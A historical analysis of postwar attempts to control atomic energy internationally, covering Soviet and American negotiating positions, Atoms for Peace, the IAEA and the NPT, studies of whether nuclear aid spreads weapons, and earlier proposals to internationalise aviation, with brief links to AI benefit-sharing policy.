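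Stalin freed the project from most of the controls that slowed other Soviet enterprises. It drew its money through the State Bank under a special heading and did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities. No outside organisation could interfere in its work or ask about it without special permission. The last clause of the decree made Beria responsible for organising foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs. According to notes on the decree published by the Wilson Center, the committee answered directly to Stalin. The party leadership abolished it in June 1953, at the meeting where Beria was arrested.

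Stalin called the bomb "problem No. 1". The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, though the Soviet Union was much poorer and had just fought a ruinous war on its own territory. Groves had predicted that a Soviet bomb would take a long time, largely because the ore inside the Soviet Union was poor. But Stalin looked for uranium abroad from the start, and Soviet engineers later mined it in East Germany as well.

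The Soviet Union kept working on a bomb during the diplomacy. On 21 June 1946, two days after Gromyko proposed a ban on atomic weapons, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) gave a new design bureau the task of developing two bombs, which it called "jet engines". One corresponded to the plutonium bomb that the Americans had tested in New Mexico, and the other to the uranium bomb they had dropped on Hiroshima. This makes Gromyko's proposal look insincere, but the United States was also making bombs while Baruch spoke, and it exploded two at Bikini atoll in the Pacific that July.

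### What Moscow wanted from the talks

Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite think Stalin did not greatly fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He expected to catch up, or to make up the difference with conventional forces. He worried much more about what foreign inspectors might expose to American bombers and to his own people. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned that any international control body would probably be American in practice.

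But Skobeltsyn did not think refusal was enough. Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) uses cables from Stalin's files to trace what happened next. On 12 October 1946 Skobeltsyn complained to Beria and Molotov that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the United Nations as a device for preserving the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

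The Americans replied that Molotov's own proposals did not mention control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add a call for permanent inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that atomic inspection should be separate from the inspection of general arms cuts, because the first would be permanent and the second temporary. The new bodies would work within the framework of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

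This exchange can be read as sincere or tactical. Stalin approved inspection in principle, though he did not have to. But Skobeltsyn and Molotov had both based their arguments on how the Soviet position looked, and Holloway's account of the letter and cables mentions no discussion of what inspectors would be allowed to see. Holloway concludes that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, which meant criticising Baruch while offering a coherent alternative. He adds that the care Stalin and Molotov took does not show that they thought an agreement possible, or even desirable. Craig and Radchenko interpret an earlier episode similarly. In their account, Stalin listened to Maxim Litvinov, a more moderate diplomat than Molotov, and made concessions on international control, but only to create a "semblance of cooperation".

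On 20 November the deputy foreign minister, Dekanozov (1946), told Stalin that the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, hoped to see him. Smith had said that Truman was interested in the control of atomic energy. This was close to the private, high-level contact that Bohr and Stimson had wanted, but Baruch was already preparing to force a vote.

Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko had conducted the talks and had no obvious reason to make Soviet policy look less flexible than it was. But this is a late recollection, and his comment about Truman leaves open how far Stalin's resolve depended on what he expected from Truman.

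### The historians' dispute

The argument over who was to blame for the failure began while the UN commission still existed. Oppenheimer (1948), in *International Control of Atomic Energy*, wrote that understanding it would require studying both Soviet policy and American politics. Later historians have differed mainly in how much weight they give each.

Those who hold Soviet policy responsible can cite what Soviet officials said in private. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, in October 1946 that his country wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) had already predicted in April that Moscow would dislike any plan that did not give it both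 full technical data on atomic explosives and the freedom to use that data without supervision. Times Higher Education's review (2009) of Craig and Radchenko's book says that Moscow, unlike Washington, had no one like Henry Stimson.

The weakness of this view is that the United States never made an offer that would have tested it. American officials disagreed about the veto, but according to the Department of Energy they did not consider concessions on the Authority or the order of the stages. Even Smith did not rule out that the Soviets might reluctantly accept something more moderate if a strong national interest required it, though he could not think of such an interest.

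Barton Bernstein and Larry Gerber are among the historians who put more of the blame on American terms and on atomic diplomacy, the attempt to use the monopoly as political leverage. There is good evidence for this too. Williams (2005) recalls in *The Quick and the Dead* that Byrnes regarded the bomb as a trump card in dealing with Stalin and Molotov. Baruch came to believe that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't". Craig and Radchenko go further, arguing that the Baruch Plan was never a serious proposal that the Soviet Union might accept. American Diplomacy's review (2009) of their book describes the plan as one of the first acts of the Cold War. Atomic diplomacy also failed. When Byrnes tried it on Molotov in London in September 1945, Molotov ignored the pressure and asked for more.

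The date of Stalin's decree counts against this view. He committed the Soviet Union to building a bomb seven months before the Acheson-Lilienthal report and ten months before Baruch spoke, so the terms of those plans cannot have caused the decision. A defender of Bernstein's position could answer that Hiroshima caused it, and that a government can start a weapons programme as insurance and later trade it away. Both points are fair, but they shift the argument from the American plans of 1946 to the use of the bomb itself, which no treaty could have undone.

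Craig and Radchenko blame both governments. Zaidi and Dafoe go further, calling the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and each would have been enough to bring it about. They list the difficulty of ordering the stages, the danger of inspection, weak support for control in both capitals, and growing tension over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement. Even a signed treaty might soon have collapsed, because monitoring was difficult and either country's politics could change.

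Craig and Radchenko similarly conclude that neither state could accept even a 1% chance that the other would cheat, according to the Times Higher Education review. Governments did accept such risks in later arms treaties, but by then each side had thousands of weapons, so a few hidden ones made little difference. In 1946 a dozen secret bombs would have exceeded the whole American stockpile.

Overdetermination is a strong claim, and it depends on the causes being separate. Suppose an agreement had to overcome four obstacles, with an even chance of overcoming each. The chance of overcoming all four would be one in sixteen if they were independent, but one in two if they all arose from a single cause. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the obstacles they identify were connected, since the strategic problems contributed to both the confusion in policy and the lack of support.

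Zaidi and Dafoe write that Stalin seems to have decided Soviet atomic diplomacy personally and left his diplomats little freedom. This is the most awkward point for their thesis. If so much depended on one man, a good part of the resistance in Moscow might have ended with his death, which they include among the events that might have changed the result.

### Whether a different approach would have worked

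According to Skorobogatov, Craig and Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* traces the first signs of the split with Moscow to August 1943, when Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb project secret. Roosevelt could have removed that grievance by following Bohr's advice in 1944 and raising the subject with Stalin before the bomb existed. But Stalin had already expanded his own project by then, and Roosevelt was poorly suited to make the approach. Craig and Radchenko think he meant to practise atomic diplomacy, and that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

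James Chace argues in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996) that the two countries might well have reached an agreement if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson's advice in the autumn of 1945. But Stimson sent Truman his memorandum on 11 September, three weeks after Stalin's decree. Under the mutual halt Stimson proposed, Stalin would have had to stop a programme he had just made his first priority, while the Americans kept the experience of having built three bombs and the plants to build more.

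If the Americans had left the Acheson-Lilienthal report unchanged, the negotiators would have avoided their quarrel over the veto, but the main Soviet objections would have remained. The report required foreign geologists to survey Soviet territory and an international staff to run Soviet plants, and it set no date for giving up the American bombs. A month after its release, Smith reported that there had been "absolutely no Soviet reaction" and that the Soviet public had not been told it existed. Skobeltsyn feared that any control body would be American in practice, an objection that applied as much to the consultants' Authority as to Baruch's. Without the veto clause, however, the Americans might have learned sooner what inspection Moscow would accept.

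A halt to American bomb production during the talks would have been a better test. A year's pause from the end of 1946 would have left the United States with only about four fewer bombs. It would also have answered an objection from *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which asked in its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. After talking to Sobolev, Lindsay concluded that a halt would do nothing to make the Russians accept inspection. He may have been right, but he was generalising from one conversation, and nobody had offered Sobolev a halt. In practice, Moscow could not have confirmed the pause without inspectors in American plants, who would also have learned how few bombs there were.

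Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". Litvinov's brief influence shows that some Soviet officials favoured a softer line. But the most likely successors included Molotov, who ran Soviet diplomacy, and Beria, who ran the bomb project. When Stalin did die, in March 1953, the new leaders kept the weapons programme going and tested a transportable hydrogen bomb that August. They had inherited a finished industry, whereas successors in 1945 would have inherited a costly plan and a ruined country. Stalin's death in 1945 might have made a limited agreement possible, such as a slower programme or a few inspected plants, but any Soviet government would have been very unlikely to leave the United States as the only country that knew how to build the bomb.

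### Preventive war

Some Americans and Britons proposed to keep the monopoly by force. Zaidi and Dafoe name the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured this. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Fielding Eliot called for an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, urged the United States to threaten war. According to someone who heard him speak, he argued that war between the two powers was inevitable and would be far worse once both had the bomb.

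The argument for preventive war was that the United States should act before its advantage ran out. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, wrote in 1947 that the years before any rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction were "our years of opportunity". Leo Szilard thought this way of thinking was spreading. In his *Letter to Stalin*, published that autumn, he reported that more and more Americans, including independent-minded ones, were telling him war was inevitable. He conceded that the United States had never started a preventive war, but Americans had also never had to fear that waiting would bring the fighting to their own cities. He urged Stalin to break the deadlock by offering a general settlement directly to the American people. Szilard had asked the attorney general for permission to send the text as a real letter, because an old law restricted private dealings with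 foreign governments. When he did not get permission, he published it as an article.

There were several reasons why Truman did not attack:

- **Public opinion.** Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and many officials thought an unprovoked attack was contrary to the country's principles.
- **Targets.** Soviet atomic plants were widely scattered, and American planners did not know where most of them were.
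- **Bombs.** The United States still had very few, and had trouble assembling and delivering them.
- **Retaliation in Europe.** The Red Army still had 175 divisions after demobilising, against about 775,000 Western soldiers in continental Europe. It could probably have occupied most of the continent.
- **Alternatives.** Many officials believed they could contain Soviet expansion with alliances and economic aid.

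Overconfidence was another restraint, because officials who expected the monopoly to last until the mid-1950s or beyond saw no urgent need to strike. Talk of preventive war became common in Washington only in 1950, after the Soviet Union had already tested the bomb that such a war was mainly meant to prevent.

The Soviet leaders do not seem to have taken the threat of coercion very seriously. Smith wrote in April 1946 that they knew the American system of government would not let the United States use its temporary lead to force an agreement on them. But public calls to bomb Soviet atomic plants gave them one more reason to refuse a uranium survey.

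### What a single case can show

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation. One large shock, such as a death or a war over Iran, could have changed the outcome, so the failure alone is weak evidence of how likely failure was. They recommend instead studying the many decisions within the episode, including how officials formed their beliefs and responded to new information.

The case shows that a country with a monopoly on a decisive weapon can seriously consider giving it up, and that its rival can build the same weapon while negotiating to ban it. The documents also rule out some explanations. Stalin's decree came before the Baruch Plan, so the plan could not have caused the Soviet bomb. But one case cannot separate causes that were always present together. Every American offer came from a government that had the bomb, went to a government that Stalin ruled, and reached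 him after Hiroshima. Research therefore cannot show how he would have answered an offer made under other conditions.

The Soviet record is also thin. Holloway recalled in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that in his early work he had only official statements, opaque military writing and whatever the American government released about Soviet forces. More became available in the late 1980s, but in 1994 he noted that the most important collections were still closed and that the participants' memoirs had suffered from censorship. One volume of recollections about Kurchatov, published in 1988, never mentions Beria. In 1992 a Russian journal printed a set of the spy documents and then had to withdraw the issue because the atomic ministry feared that two of the documents would help other countries build a bomb.

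Public statements are a poor guide to Soviet intentions. In a November 1945 speech, Molotov promised that the Soviet Union would have "atomic energy and many other things, too". In a letter in The Spectator's *Russia and Atomic Energy* (1945), a reader objected to the magazine's view that Molotov was replying to an American general's prediction of atomic armament, because the official text put the words in a passage on peaceful reconstruction. The reader was right about the text, but Stalin had ordered the bomb that August. The cables released since then are more candid, but they mostly show Stalin approving the wording of proposals and do not show what he would have wanted in return for stopping work on the bomb.

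## Sharing peaceful benefits through Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs, and the United States had given up on international ownership of atomic energy. It now planned to keep its weapons and offer reactors, fuel and training to other countries that promised not to make bombs and agreed to inspections. The offer was meant for the many countries that had neither bombs nor reactors. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb in 1946, soon became a supplier too.

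Policy writers, including those now working on AI, distinguish benefit sharing from access sharing. Benefit sharing gives others the products or income of a technology without the means to make the technology itself. Access sharing lets them use the technology on the owner's terms. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed supplying electricity from internationally owned plants, which would have been benefit sharing. A reactor on the customer's own soil is access sharing, and if the customer can also fuel it and extract the plutonium, the supplier has provided much of the means to make a bomb.

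### Eisenhower's common pool

President Eisenhower gave his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (Eisenhower, 1953) at the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He conceded that the American nuclear monopoly had ended several years earlier and that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn what the nuclear powers knew. He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, give uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity for regions short of power.

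The pool avoided two obstacles that had blocked agreement in 1946. No contributor had to admit inspectors to its territory, because the agency could measure what arrived. Governments could also start with small amounts, so nobody had to risk much by going first. Eisenhower saw it as a great virtue of the plan that they could begin before everyone accepted a system of worldwide inspection.

For the same reasons, the pool would have done little to disarm anyone. Eisenhower hoped it would begin to shrink the world's atomic stockpiles, but a government could deliver some material and make more at home. The ratio of contributions also mattered, and he left it to private talks. Suppose the United States had ten times as much fissile material as the Soviet Union. If each gave an amount equal to 5% of the American stock, the Soviet Union would lose half of its own.

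The Soviet government raised a different objection in April 1954. It pointed out that a country could increase its supply of bomb material while using atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The American consultants had built their 1946 plan around this fact, but Eisenhower's speech did not mention it.

### The Agency of 1957

According to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, governments approved the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it began work the following year. The fuel pool achieved very little. The United States offered the IAEA 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but most countries that wanted fuel preferred to deal directly with a supplier. Congress had loosened the McMahon Act in 1954 to allow such deals, and Washington had signed dozens of them by the time the IAEA opened.

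The IAEA became a promoter and an inspector instead of a bank. Its statute required it to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help did not serve any military purpose. The inspection and accounting became known as safeguards, and at first they covered only the plants and materials that a country had received through the IAEA or had agreed to place under inspection. The IAEA did not run power plants or own mines, and it could not search a country for hidden sites. If it found a violation, it could stop its own help and report the country to the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

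### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, turned these scattered arrangements into a general bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union had drafted most of it together. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, although France and China did not join until 1992. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

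In return, the treaty recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy (quoted in Volpe, 2017) and promised them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but with no date set, as in the American plans of 1946.

| | Atomic Development Authority (1946 plan) | Eisenhower's pool (1953 proposal) | IAEA (from 1957) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
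|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns dangerous plants | The Authority | Governments | Governments | Governments |
| Existing bombs | Their owner gives them up eventually | Their owners keep them but give up some material | Outside its powers | Five countries keep them and promise to negotiate |
| What other countries receive | Electricity, and licensed reactors | Fissile material for peaceful use | Technical help | A right to peaceful technology |
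| Inspection | Everywhere | None needed for contributions | Supplied or volunteered plants | All peaceful material in members without bombs |

The bargain was much easier to accept than the Baruch Plan because it required less of everyone. The leading countries kept their arsenals. Most of the other countries had no weapons programme, so arming was worth little to them in the earlier calculation for the commitment problem. Any member may also leave on three months' notice, which limited their losses if others broke the deal. Countries with a strong reason to want the bomb could stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did.

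### India's CIRUS reactor

India showed what could go wrong. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply it with a 40-megawatt research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water that slowed the reactor's neutrons. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not exist yet, and neither supplier obtained a right to inspect.

CIRUS started up in 1960. It ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and make into fuel itself, so Canada could not stop the reactor by withholding fuel. At full power it could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. India then built a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, to extract the plutonium. It used a chemical method the United States had declassified, and an American company helped design the plant. The Acheson-Lilienthal report would have reserved both the reactor and the plant for the Authority.

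In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned India that Canada would regard any nuclear explosion using Canadian equipment as a breach of their agreement. Indira Gandhi's government did not accept this interpretation. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, the kind American and Soviet engineers had proposed for digging canals and mines. Canada suspended its nuclear help within days and ended it in 1976, but it could not take back the reactor, the plutonium or the training.

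CIRUS undoubtedly supplied the plutonium for the test, but India might have built a similar reactor a few years later without outside help. India had capable physicists, its own uranium and, after China's test of 1964, a strong reason to want a bomb. Receiving CIRUS certainly saved India time and money, and the promise of peaceful use gave it political cover until the day of the test.

### Statistical tests of nuclear aid

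To test whether peaceful nuclear aid generally spreads weapons, Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The link held even for aid that looks harmless, such as training scientists. He supported the statistics with case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

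*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) examined a much narrower kind of help, which Kroenig called sensitive assistance. This meant helping a state design or build a bomb, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it build plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He left out reactors, training and fuel services. He counted twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000, of which China, Israel and Pakistan had the bomb by the end of the period.

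Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the yearly risk that a country without the bomb will acquire it. Using data on 156 countries, and allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, he found that sensitive assistance raised the risk by 711%. Among the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, it raised the risk by 338%.

These figures are very imprecise. Kroenig's standard error for the main estimate implies a 95% range from about two to about 28 times. The result held when he removed any one of China, Israel or Pakistan from the data, but not when he removed any two. His case histories are more persuasive. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant, gave it a bomb design and trained its scientists, and Israel assembled its first weapon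 in 1967.

Kroenig also tested whether foreign help with building a research or power reactor had the same effect. Countries that received such help were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb, and in some versions this negative estimate was statistically significant. He suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working as intended, with countries giving up weapons in exchange for reactors. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's broader claim. The following year, Kroenig and three other scholars replied to Fuhrmann in the journal *International Security*, in an exchange published as *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

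Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reviews this literature and adds a test of its own. It cites a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow as one that links assistance to weapons. Brown and Kaplow examined the IAEA's technical aid and found that countries receiving help related to the fuel cycle (the steps from ore to spent fuel) were more likely to seek the bomb. If they are right, the IAEA has made some of the weapons work it inspects for easier to do.

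Miller asked whether countries with nuclear power were more likely to start a weapons programme. Between 1954 and 2000, the chance of starting one in a given year was 0.51% for countries with a power reactor running or under construction, and 0.20% for the rest. This gap is large in relative terms but is based on only about four programmes in the first group and eleven in the second. After Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds were only 1.4 times as high in countries with nuclear power, and he could not distinguish this from no effect. The estimated effect was negative in seven of his nine main models. Among countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

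Miller admits that an effect is hard to detect with so few cases, so his result does not show that reactors are harmless. He also excluded research reactors because he was studying electricity programmes. The two best-known American and Canadian contributions to India's bomb, CIRUS and its heavy water, therefore fall outside both his measure of nuclear energy and Kroenig's measure of sensitive assistance.

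| Study | Help or technology measured | Main result | Would supplying CIRUS count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements, 1950–2000 | More weapons programmes and more bombs | Yes |
| Kroenig | Bomb designs, weapons-grade material, enrichment and plutonium plants | About eight times the risk of acquiring a bomb | No |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle | More likely to seek weapons | No, because Canada supplied it directly |
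| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | No clear effect | No, because it was a research reactor |

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Help with enrichment, plutonium extraction or bomb design very probably speeds up a weapons programme. The evidence that ordinary power reactors do so is weak. Large research reactors and training lie in between, so the answer researchers get depends on whether they group these with power stations or with plutonium plants.

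### Did the aid cause the weapons?

Countries that want a bomb have more reason to ask for nuclear help, so aid can be correlated with weapons even if it doesn't make them more likely. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb, that 16 of the 20 receive aid, and that a quarter build a bomb, both among those that receive aid and among those that don't. Suppose also that 20 of the other 80 countries receive aid and that none of the 80 builds a bomb. Four of the 36 recipients would then build a bomb, or 11%, compared with one of the 64 other countries, or 1.6%. Recipients would be about seven times as likely to build a bomb, even though aid had no effect.

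In this example, a quarter of the countries that want a bomb succeed, whether or not they receive aid, so comparing only those countries removes the illusion. Kroenig made this kind of comparison when he estimated the effect of aid on countries with weapons programmes. He found a smaller effect there, which is consistent with selection explaining part of the larger one, although the two samples differ in other ways. But some of these countries wanted the bomb more than others, and the keenest may have tried hardest to find a supplier.

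Kroenig also matched each recipient with a similar country that had received no sensitive nuclear help, and the estimated effect grew. He could match countries on income, industry, rivals, alliances and trade, but not on how badly their leaders wanted a bomb.

Suppliers also choose their customers, and Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) finds that they favour allies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with a powerful enemy is therefore more likely to receive help, and it also has more reason to want a bomb. Selection can also hide a real effect of nuclear help if suppliers refuse the most worrying customers. Miller doubts that such refusals explain his result, because he found only one country, Libya, that outsiders had prevented from building any power reactors.

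### What supply bought the leader

Defenders of Atoms for Peace can point out that few countries built bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes and did not seek weapons between 1945 and 2009. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, calls efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons "mostly successful". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, broadly agrees but sees new reasons to doubt that the record will last.

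The better argument for supplying reactors is that it made weapons work easier to detect and more expensive to pursue. The low number does not by itself support the policy, because CNAS attributes it partly to American promises to defend allies, and many countries may never have wanted a bomb.

Reactors are hard to hide and usually come with safeguards, and foreign suppliers know what a customer has bought. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in about 15% of cases when the country had a nuclear energy programme, and in about 52% when it did not. But their assessments of countries with energy programmes were no more accurate overall, because they overestimated those countries' weapons programmes much more often. The comparison also depends on which assessments the government chose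 to release.

Supplying nuclear materials also gave the United States leverage. Sweden started its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to make plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s it depended on American heavy water, and its officials had concluded that reactors using American enriched uranium would be cheaper. Those reactors would come with inspections and produce plutonium less suited to bombs. At a 1977 meeting in Taiwan, most officials wanted to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon provide half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

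All three were friendly to the United States. Taiwan and South Korea also risked losing American military protection, so fuel was only part of the pressure. Miller calls these easy cases for his argument. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan acquired the bomb while running energy programmes, and the United States either did not threaten sanctions or could not make them effective.

A supplier can also lose its influence while the recipient keeps the technology. The United States gave Iran civilian nuclear help from 1957 to 1979, one of the cases in Fuhrmann's later book that the Rising Powers Initiative summarises. The Iranian revolution ended American influence in Tehran, but the research reactor and many of the trained staff remained.

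The suppliers tightened their terms after India's test. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export rules, and during the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted sales of enrichment and plutonium plants to five countries, including Brazil and Pakistan. From 1978, American law required most customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants, including those they had built themselves. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

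Inspectors still mainly checked what governments declared, as they would have under the Soviet plan of 1947. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a large secret enrichment effort during the 1980s while the IAEA inspected its declared sites. Governments agreed on stronger inspection rights in 1997, but each country can decide whether to accept them.

### Fuel banks and the fear of a cut-off

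The United States was able to stop Taiwan because it could credibly threaten to withhold fuel. The same threat gives customers a reason to enrich uranium themselves, and an enrichment plant can also make material for bombs. A leader therefore has trouble both promising reliable supply and threatening to cut it off. It can promise to cut off only countries that seek weapons, but customers have to trust its judgement of which countries those are.

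Fuel banks are meant to solve this problem by putting a reserve under neutral control. The IAEA opened one in Kazakhstan in 2017 with money from several governments, the European Union and the American investor Warren Buffett. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor. A country can buy from it if its normal supply fails for reasons other than technical or commercial ones, provided it has a safeguards agreement and the IAEA has no unresolved concerns about its compliance. Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia.

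Such a bank protects a customer well against a supplier that breaks a contract over an unrelated quarrel. It gives much less protection to a government that expects a dispute over its own nuclear work, because the bank could refuse to supply it for the same reason other suppliers would. One reactor load of uranium would not last long in a country with many reactors, and the country would still need a factory to turn the uranium into fuel rods. Miller counts only twelve countries that make these rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of them are members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

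Iran had reason to distrust foreign suppliers of enriched uranium. In the 1970s the shah's government lent money to a French enrichment plant and bought an indirect share in it, which entitled Iran to part of the output. After the revolution, Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials later cited this when they insisted on enriching at home. The argument also gave them cover, since Iran had pursued a secret weapons programme. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites.

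Washington has also asked customers to give up fuel-making. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan that meet this "Gold Standard". Miller thinks the United States should not demand it of everyone, because a country that objects can buy its reactors from Russia, which does not set this condition. The United States would then lose the sale and its influence over what the country did next.

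## Offers to share aircraft, satellites, missile defence and other technologies

Governments have also proposed to share aircraft, weapon locks, satellites, missile defences and mining equipment. Some of these proposals failed for the same reasons as the atomic plans, and some succeeded. For each, it is useful to ask what the proposer offered, what the leading country would have kept, whether the recipient could rely on the promise, and whether the recipient would have had to give up its own programme. The five cases below are well-known examples chosen for contrast, so the number of successes among them is not evidence of how often sharing works.

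### Airliners and bombers at Geneva

Zaidi and Dafoe call the campaign for international control of aviation the next best analogy to the atomic plans. In *Technological Internationalism*, Zaidi (2021) describes how British and American campaigners who had wanted to put aircraft under a world body turned to atomic energy after August 1945.

Many people in Britain between the wars feared a surprise attack by bombers that would destroy a country's cities and its will to fight within days or weeks. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) calls this the "knock-out blow". Banning bombers would not have removed the danger, because a government could fit bombs to its airliners. The country with the most airliners would then have had the strongest air force.

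At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, France proposed international ownership as a solution to this problem. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) describes the plan. Only international "unions" could own large transport aircraft. They would choose the routes, license companies to fly them, and divide orders for new aircraft among the member states. The League could requisition the whole fleet against an aggressor. Member states would keep their airfields and smaller aircraft, but would promise never to seize the fleet for themselves. The American consultants of 1946 used much the same reasoning about reactors, which they also considered too useful to ban and too dangerous to leave to governments.

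The French memorandum left its most important number blank, defining a large aeroplane as one weighing more than "x" tons when empty. It also left the international fleet exposed to seizure, since each government would own the airfields where the aircraft landed. The British internationalist Philip Noel Baker tried to avoid this danger in his 1934 plan for a League air force by putting its bases in small countries such as Sweden, where no powerful government could capture them. He estimated that a thousand aircraft would cost at most £20 million a year, a fifth of what European countries were spending on their air forces.

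France may not have expected anyone to accept its offer. Louis Aubert, one of the planners, privately called the idea of common action against aggressors "unreal" and the plan "real as a tactic" (Davies, *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, 2004). Davies still argues that France later made more concessions than any other great power. Britain ignored the plan at first. A year later it made its own proposal to abolish military aviation and control civil aviation, but wanted an exception for "police bombing" in its empire. The American delegate replied that geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable for the United States, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Regulation of Aviation* (1933).

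Germany had the least reason to accept. The Versailles treaty had forbidden it an air force, so its airliners were the only large aircraft it could legally own. Under the proposal, it would have handed them to a body in which its former enemies had great influence, in return for protection by a League that had no forces. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks ended in June 1934.

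### The American lead in transport aircraft

In 1932 no country had a decisive lead in aviation, but by 1944 the United States did. American companies built more than 17,000 transport aircraft between July 1940 and September 1944, according to Benson's *Rivals of a Kind*. Britain had agreed to concentrate on combat aircraft and rely on American transports. It received 1,400 of them, while its own manufacturers were making almost none.

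At a conference in Chicago in November 1944, Australia and New Zealand, which were behind in aviation, proposed an international authority that would own the aircraft on the main intercontinental routes and run the services. They argued that competition between national airlines could cause another war. They also had commercial reasons to want such a body, as did Britain. *Wings for Peace* (Zaidi, 2021) finds that British supporters of a strong international regime hoped it would protect their industry and slow the spread of American airlines.

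The United States would have given up a large commercial advantage and received little that it could not get by bargaining. An Australian government cable that September, DFAT's *Commonwealth Government to Fraser* (1944), reported American and Soviet opposition. The Soviet Union then stayed away from Chicago. Brazil moved that the conference endorse international ownership as an aim but declare it premature, and the motion passed. The New Zealand Herald's *World Aviation* (1944) reported that only Australia and New Zealand voted against it, but the Australian delegate told his government in *Drakeford to Forde* (1944) that several other states had dissented. France then asked the conference to consider running one main route internationally as a trial, but the chairman ruled this out of order.

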